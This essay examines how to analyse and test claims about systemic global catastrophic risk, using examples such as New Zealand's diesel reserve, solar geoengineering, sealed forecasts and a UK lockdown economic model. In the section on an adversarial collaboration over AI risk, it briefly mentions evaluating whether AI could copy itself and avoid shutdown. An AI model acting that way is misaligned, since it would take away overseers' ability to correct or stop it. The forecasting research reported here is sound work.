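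In March 2026, conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. James (2026) reports in *NZ Fuel Situation*, a post on a local news site, that New Zealand then had about 28 days' supply of diesel on shore and had imported all its fuel already refined since its refinery closed in 2022. The government spent up to 21.6 million New Zealand dollars on storage tanks at Marsden Point, the former refinery site, and arranged a diesel reserve of about 90 million litres, or nine days' normal use. Its plan for a severe shortage would limit what the public can buy at the pump but set no cap for food and freight companies that follow fuel-saving plans (New Zealand Government, *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan*, 2026). In October the government extended the reserve until August 2027, citing farming and freight among its reasons (Xinhua, *New Zealand extends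 strategic diesel reserve to August 2027*, 2026).

Boyd and Wilson had described this weakness, but the government's statements give the conflict and the state of the oil market as the reasons for the reserve. Ministers could recognise the problem from the stuck tankers, without a theory of global catastrophe.

Such a theory might still have changed the size of the reserve. Suppose growing and delivering food takes a fifth of the country's diesel. Nine days' supply, if reserved for food, would then last 45 days. That is enough to cover a shipping delay but not a nuclear winter, which could last for years. A country preparing for one would need a domestic source of fuel, such as biodiesel from its own crops.

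A better example is Lara Mani and colleagues' search for "pinch points", places where volcanoes are close to shipping lanes, undersea cables and other infrastructure that much of the world depends on. Jehn and colleagues list South East Asia, the Mediterranean and the Pacific Northwest as the regions most in danger. A volcanologist who ranked volcanoes by eruption size would probably put most of the volcanoes in these regions well below the supervolcanoes.

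The Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022 supports Mani's point about location. It was the most intense eruption recorded by modern instruments, and it cut Tonga's communication cables, but it had little effect on the rest of the world because it was in the middle of the Pacific. A government that accepted the argument might monitor a moderate volcano beside a busy strait before a larger, remote one. It might also pay for alternative shipping and cable routes, which would be useful if a war closed the strait instead. But Mani's case still needs a link from disruption to mass death. In 2010 a modest eruption in Iceland grounded most flights in Europe for about a week and cost billions of dollars without causing a famine.

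Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, and protein from microbes that feed on methane. Factories such as paper mills and breweries could switch to making some of them. A specialist in nuclear winter could easily think of researching these foods but might decide that it wasn't worth the money. Suppose a research programme is worth funding if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points of risk, and that this one would remove 0.06 by helping after a nuclear war, 0.04 after a volcanic eruption and 0.01 after an asteroid impact. Three specialists who each counted only their own hazard would all reject it, although it would remove 0.11 points in total. Finding the total doesn't require complexity science, but someone has to be responsible for all three hazards. Microbial protein would be little use after a long failure of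 the power grid, because making it takes factories and electricity.

Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend backups and modular infrastructure, which can split into parts that work on their own. Specialists had already discovered many of the individual measures. For example, after Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's electricity grid, operators switched it to manual control. Systems thinking adds the general rule that separable parts are safer, but the rule has exceptions. Countries connected to the European grid can send each other power in an emergency, although Jehn and colleagues cite the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a sign that the connections can also be a weakness. A grid that separates only in an emergency can keep most of the benefits of both connection and separation, provided that a person or device recognises the emergency in time.

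### Solar geoengineering

Some decisions lower one risk and raise another, so a ranked list of hazards is not much help in making them. Solar geoengineering is the hardest example. Putting reflective particles in the stratosphere or brightening clouds would reduce warming. It might also keep the climate from crossing some tipping points, though Futerman said in 2022 that hardly anyone had studied this. But governments might quarrel over how much to cool the planet, and an interruption could cause rapid warming, known as termination shock.

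Another catastrophe would probably cause the interruption, because people would otherwise have good reason to restart the geoengineering. Seth Baum calls this a "double catastrophe". Futerman's early work on nuclear war suggested that it might not be worse than either disaster alone. Suppose soot from a war would cool the planet by 5°C, and losing the reflective particles would warm it by 1°C. The survivors would face 4°C of cooling. The extra degree of warming would remain when the soot cleared after some years. If a pandemic stopped the geoengineering, there would be no soot to offset the warming.

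Futerman described his result as uncertain, but it could matter a great deal to the decision. Suppose geoengineering has these effects on the risk of collapse, in percentage points:

- less damage from climate change: −0.5
- more conflict between governments: +0.2
- interruption: a 5% chance, which would add 10 points if it happened: +0.5

The total is +0.2, so geoengineering makes the world more dangerous. If half of all interruptions came from nuclear wars, and the interruption did no extra harm in those cases, the last item would fall to 0.25 and the total to −0.05, so geoengineering would make the world slightly safer. The numbers are hypothetical, and −0.05 is too close to zero to act on. But the sign depends on how the two hazards interact, and analysts who assessed climate change and nuclear war separately would have had no reason to calculate that. This is the section's best case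 for systemic analysis, because the interaction can reverse the decision.

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman called for a "risk-risk-risk-risk-risk analysis" that would compare all the ways geoengineering raises and lowers risk. He wasn't sure that good methods for it existed yet. Even deciding whether to fund research is difficult, because research could make people both more likely to use geoengineering and better at using it safely.

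People also have options besides yes and no. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could largely avoid a termination shock by keeping spare equipment in several places, since they would have some months to resume before much of the warming returned. Spare equipment would protect against a regional disaster or a terrorist attack, but not against a collapse that disabled every country that had it.

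### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Calculations like this one need probabilities, and people may not have any they trust. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the full range of outcomes or how likely each one is. Halstead would still use best-guess probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts run each policy through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They then choose a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures. They often measure failure by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result that any policy achieves in the same future.

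The table gives a made-up chance of collapse, in per cent, for three policies in three futures.

| Policy | Mild warming | Severe warming | Severe warming and a pandemic that stops geoengineering | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Geoengineering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Geoengineering with backups | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, avoiding geoengineering has the highest expected value. At 70%, 29% and 1%, geoengineering without backups does, and at 50%, 40% and 10%, geoengineering with backups does. The policy with backups has the smallest regret whatever the probabilities, so people who can't agree on probabilities might still agree on that policy.

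They would also have to agree on which futures to include. If someone added one in which the backups provoked a war, the policy might lose its advantage, and leaving that future out amounts to judging it too unlikely to matter. The United States Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, but it could simulate futures from long records of the river's flow, and nobody has comparable records for global collapse.

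Planetary boundaries, which cover nine environmental processes, are a form of precaution. Halstead called them arbitrary and complained that the researchers behind them had proposed a threshold for a "Hothouse Earth" at 2°C of warming, the same as the Paris Agreement's target, without an argument for it. He also thought a boundary wrongly implies that nothing people do matters once they have crossed it, but he accepted that an agreed line can be useful in political negotiations.

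Futerman's defence, that people have to draw a line somewhere, is good when the danger is known to rise. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is arbitrary, and 48 or 52 would also make sense, but plenty of evidence shows that faster cars kill more people. For some of the boundaries, the evidence that crossing them endangers civilisation is much weaker. Futerman also cited Baum and Handoh's work on such thresholds, and asked why it would be unreasonable to put the chance that leaving the boundaries threatens humanity above 1%. That came close to Halstead's rule, because someone who gives a probability can calculate an expected value, and he and Halstead would then be arguing about whether the 1% is right.

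Futerman conceded that boundaries are a poor guide to priorities, and that precaution fails when every option is dangerous. For example, using geoengineering could be reckless, but so could letting the planet warm. *The need for a new narrative in an era of systemic existential threats*, a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, has the same problem. It suggests precaution and limits as alternatives to formal risk assessment, and argues that people should not trade existential risks off against other objectives. That rule might stop a government from accepting a risk of extinction for economic growth, but it can't help a government that must accept more of one existential risk to reduce another.

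### Has any government done this?

Arnscheidt and colleagues want governments to set up central offices responsible for global catastrophic risk, and Boyd and Wilson have suggested a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. No official is responsible for weaknesses that several departments share, and either proposal could make up for that.

Finland already plans in something like this way. Since 2003 its government has organised security planning around the functions society can't do without, such as leadership, the economy and essential supplies, instead of around a list of threats. It also stores at least six months' supply of grain. But Finland was stockpiling long before 2003, partly because of its experience of war and its dependence on imports by sea, so the grain isn't evidence that the new planning changed anything.

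In December 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks and a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy resembles a systems approach, because people need food and water whatever the cause of the catastrophe. The assessment, which RAND published in 2024, is closer to a list, covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI in turn.

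There is no clear case in either country of officials dropping a plan based on separate hazards because a systemic assessment pointed to a better one. A government could test for this effect cheaply by asking officials to rank ten proposals before and after reading such an assessment, while a second group does the same with an equally long report on separate hazards. The difference between the groups would give a rough estimate of how likely the assessment is to change a choice. Estimating the gain would be harder, because someone would have to judge whether the new choices were better.

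## How to state a systemic claim so that it can fail

An assessment that changes officials' minds is useful only if it is right, and nobody can check it by waiting for the catastrophe. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of a global collapse is 2% a year and another thinks it is 1%. Each collapse doubles the odds in favour of 2%, and each year without one lowers them by about 1%. If 2% is correct, the evidence gained in an average year, measured in natural logarithms, is

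0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.003914

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes an average of ln 20 ÷ 0.003914 ≈ 765 years if the correct rate is 2% a year, and about 960 years if it is 1%. At 2%, those 765 years would include about 15 global collapses. If the event were extinction, nobody would be left to record the first.

The earlier steps in a chain happen more often, so researchers can test them sooner. By the same calculation, distinguishing a 40% yearly chance of a smaller crisis from a 20% chance takes about 29 years. One food crisis affects dozens of importing countries, which gives researchers many measurements, though not independent ones.

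### What to write down in advance

Someone who makes a claim about one of these steps should first write down what would count against it. She needs to name a variable and who publishes it, a threshold, a time window and a probability. She also needs to give a baseline model's forecast of the same event and name a belief or policy she will give up if her claim fails. The threshold and the time window rule out most of the ways to avoid refutation described earlier. Turchin's 2017 forecast of political violence had both, but it had no probability or baseline.

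Simple baselines are hard to beat. In 2022 a tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm either.

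The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Cascades pose the same problem, because a forecast of "no cascade" is right almost every year. A better test is a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a shock of a stated size occurs.

### How to score a probability

To judge probabilities, a referee needs a score that works over many forecasts. The most common is the Brier score:

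Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The referee averages the scores, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating your confidence makes the score worse on average. If you think an event has an 80% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If you say 100% instead, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

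The tournament provides a real example. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%, which would give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both scores are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better.

The Brier score is of little use for very rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% can expect to score 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100. Telling them apart would take a very large number of forecasts. This is another reason to score the intermediate steps, whose probabilities are usually closer to 50%.

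### Is the world food system fragile?

The claim "the world food system is fragile" doesn't rule anything out. People who make it often mean that when one exporter stops selling, others follow and the shortage grows, which is a claim we can turn into a forecast. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a country that supplies 10% of the wheat traded worldwide bans exports for a year. The baseline model leaves out cascades, so every other government in it keeps selling. Other exporters replace 6 of the 10 percentage points from their stocks, so world imports fall by 4%.

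The systemic forecaster expects each tonne withdrawn to make other governments withdraw another half tonne on average. The formula for cascade size then gives a total withdrawal of 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%. Stocks replace the same 6 points, so world imports fall by 14%.

Neither forecast will be exactly right. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the systemic model gives an 84% chance that imports fall by more than 9%, which is halfway between the two forecasts. The baseline gives a 16% chance. The complete claim looks like this:

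| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | A country that supplies about 10% of world wheat exports bans them for a year |
| Variable and source | World wheat imports, from United Nations trade statistics, compared with the average of the previous three years |
| Threshold | A fall of more than 9% |
| Time window | Twelve months from the start of the ban |
| Probability | 84% |
| Baseline | 16%, from a model in which no other government restricts exports |
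| What to give up | If the claim fails in two such shocks, the belief that bans spread this strongly, and any grain reserve bought only to cover the extra 10 points |

If imports fall by 12%, the systemic forecaster scores 0.03 and the baseline 0.71, and the odds shift towards the systemic model by a factor of about 5 (84 ÷ 16). On average, fewer than three such shocks would bring the odds to 20 to 1. World food prices peaked in 2008, 2011 and 2022, so this might take a few decades rather than 765 years.

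Both sides should also publish the size of the fall. Falls of 8% and 1% would both count as failures, but 8% would suggest a weaker cascade and 1% would suggest none. They should count the export bans too, in case shared bad weather, rather than the bans, caused the fall.

If the claim passed its test, it would support only one link in the causal chain. Separate claims would have to cover whether a 14% fall in wheat imports leads to famine and whether famine brings down governments.

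### Sealed forecasts

A public forecast of food shortages might cause them by leading governments to hoard grain. Researchers could avoid this by sealing the forecast until the event is over, as a group at ETH Zurich did with financial bubbles. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) starts from a reinforcing feedback in which buyers imitate one another, and their buying raises prices and attracts more buyers. Prices then rise faster than exponentially, and the group fits a curve to this pattern to estimate when the bubble will end.

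Researchers forecasting financial bubbles kept each forecast secret but published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. An independent server recorded the date. The researchers also promised to reveal every forecast about six months later, including the failures. They concentrated on more moderate bubbles rather than specifically on great crashes, which happen once or twice a decade at most, because getting a reliable result on great crashes would take too long compared with an academic career. For the same reason, a systemic researcher should test claims about food crises rather than the end of civilisation.

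In May 2010 they revealed their first four forecasts and counted two as successes, Brazil's share index and gold. A bubble in European corporate bonds had ended before they forecast its end. Cotton fell by 12% during the forecast period but then recovered.

But the group had not defined success in advance, and admitted that it would have been better to do so. The largest fall in Brazil's index came about two weeks after the forecast period, but the group still counted the forecast as a success because other measures, such as the share of days on which the index rose, had turned down before the period ended. Gold fell by 13% and then climbed to new records in 2010 and 2011, which would be unusual after the end of a bubble.

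A third round had 25 forecasts with dates. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) grade each forecast −1, 0 or 1, using a method they call "somewhat subjective", and give about 15 of them the top mark for timing. However, at least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last prices the group used, so the forecasts were much closer to one independent test than to 25. The authors also give no baseline for the grades, such as the share of randomly chosen assets that would have passed in the same weeks. Sealing a forecast stops people from altering or hiding it, but they can still decide afterwards what counts as success.

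### The British economy in lockdown

In 2020, economists made a more impressive forecast of a cascade. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that divides the British economy into 55 industries. Each day, every industry orders supplies, draws on its stocks and produces what it can. If an industry lacks workers, its customers may run out of supplies, and if it lacks customers, it orders less from its suppliers. Industry analysts judged which supplies each industry could not do without for two months. A steelmaker, for example, needs iron and energy but can manage without restaurants.

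The original paper, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), came out on 21 May 2020, before anyone knew the result for the second quarter. It can be compared with other forecasts made that month:

| | Fall in GDP from the last quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues' model | 21.5% |
| Median of banks and other institutions | 16.6% |
| Bank of England | 30% |
| Official estimate after the quarter ended | 22.1% |

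The model was off by 0.6 points, while the others were off by 5.5 and 7.9. This is only one forecast, made when the quarter was already half over.

To find out how much of this was luck, Pichler and colleagues ran 30 versions of the model with different assumptions about the initial shock and about how much industries depend on each other. In the strictest versions, a shortage of any one input limits an industry's whole output, much as Manheim's fragile system needs every one of its parts. With the most severe shocks, these versions produced a fall of about 50%. With a shock like the one in the original forecast but no such bottlenecks, the fall was about 5 percentage points too small. So the links between industries made the recession worse, but far less than they would have if every link had been essential.

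The total can't show exactly how strong the links were, because a milder shock with stricter dependence gives a similar figure. Results for separate industries help distinguish these cases, and they were mixed. In the version of the model the team chose with hindsight, car production fell to 63% of its normal level, compared with just over 20% in reality, and air transport fell to about 50%, compared with 3%.

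The model did better with two industries that lockdown barely affected directly. Public administration kept working almost as normal, but a group of scientific and technical services fell to about 75% of its usual output because its customers ordered less. The model reproduced this difference, which an analyst studying each industry separately would probably have missed.

It also makes a prediction that nobody has tested. In one version of the model, if the British repair and installation industry loses 80% of its capacity, total output falls by about half within a month, even though the industry makes up less than half a percent of the economy. A baseline that used only the industry's size would predict hardly any effect.

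### Many models, one problem

Giving many teams the same data, questions and deadline is a fairer test than letting one team choose a problem that suits its model. During the pandemic, dozens of groups sent weekly forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths to a shared collection. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 of the models with a naive baseline in which deaths continued at their latest level. About two-thirds of the models were more accurate than the baseline, and a combination of the models was more consistently accurate than any single one.

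A third of the models, many of them built by specialists, did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Without the shared test, nobody could have known which models these were. Researchers who model food trade could run a similar comparison the next time a large exporter stops selling, if they agreed on the questions beforehand and included a model without cascades.

### When opponents design the test

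Critics are more likely to accept a test that they helped to design. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would change their minds. They wanted questions with answers by 2030 that bore on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how little their estimates moved:

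| Group | Median estimate at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. One of their strongest questions was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But they expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 5%. The groups were also uncertain about different things. The worried group cared most about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

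This is a problem for the plan to test intermediate steps, because people can agree on the result of a test and still disagree about the catastrophe. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence of this, since its most accurate short-term forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest. A good record of predicting export bans gives little reason to trust someone's forecasts of extinction.

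Opponents can find out in advance whether a test matters to them by writing down what they would believe after each result. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a food crisis causes global collapse this century at 2%, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the wheat claim passes. She might move to 5% if it passes and 1% if it fails. Her answers are consistent, because

25% × 5% + 75% × 1% = 2%

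If the average came to 4%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. A code repository for the AI study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, includes an imaginary forecaster whose estimate stays at 3% whatever the answer to a question about cyberattacks, so that question can't test her view. If Halstead and Futerman both said their estimates would stay the same whether or not the wheat claim proved true, they should look for a different claim.

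Adversarial collaboration can be useful even without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. This could be valuable for systemic claims, since a cascade may well spread through wheat markets but not through rice markets.

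### What should scenarios be judged by?

Defenders of systemic analysis can object that much of their work isn't meant to predict. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman says that scenarios map what could happen. He planned storylines in which different ways of governing solar geoengineering face different catastrophes, to find common failures. He points out that a good scenario is so specific that its probability is practically zero.

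A story in which a particular drought leads to a particular coup in 2034 will almost certainly not come true, and it would be silly to give it a bad Brier score for that. But people can still write such stories well or badly, and there are at least two ways to tell which they have done.

One way to test a scenario exercise is to check whether its storylines cover later surprises. Suppose a workshop writes 30 storylines. Five years later, judges who haven't read them list the ten biggest surprises of the period, and other judges find six of the ten in the storylines. If students who spent an afternoon on the same task at the start covered five, then six is weak evidence that the workshop helped. Both groups would have to write the same number of storylines in similar detail, because a thousand vague ones would cover almost anything.

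The other test is whether scenarios improve decisions, since good coverage doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country wasn't ready for one. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's recommendations.

Researchers could measure how scenario exercises affect decisions by randomly assigning half the teams of officials to work through scenarios and the rest to spend the same time on ordinary briefings. All the teams would then manage the same simulated food crisis, and the researchers would compare how many people each team left without food. Someone other than the scenario writers should design the crisis, because otherwise officials might do well only by remembering the storylines.

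People can explore a storyline without giving it a probability, but they need one when they use the storyline to ask for money. Suppose a grain reserve costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a crisis like the one in the story. Buying it makes financial sense only if the chance of such a crisis while the reserve lasts is above 2%. A researcher who recommends the reserve on these grounds is therefore claiming that the chance is above 2%, and others can ask her to write that claim down with a variable, a threshold and a date.
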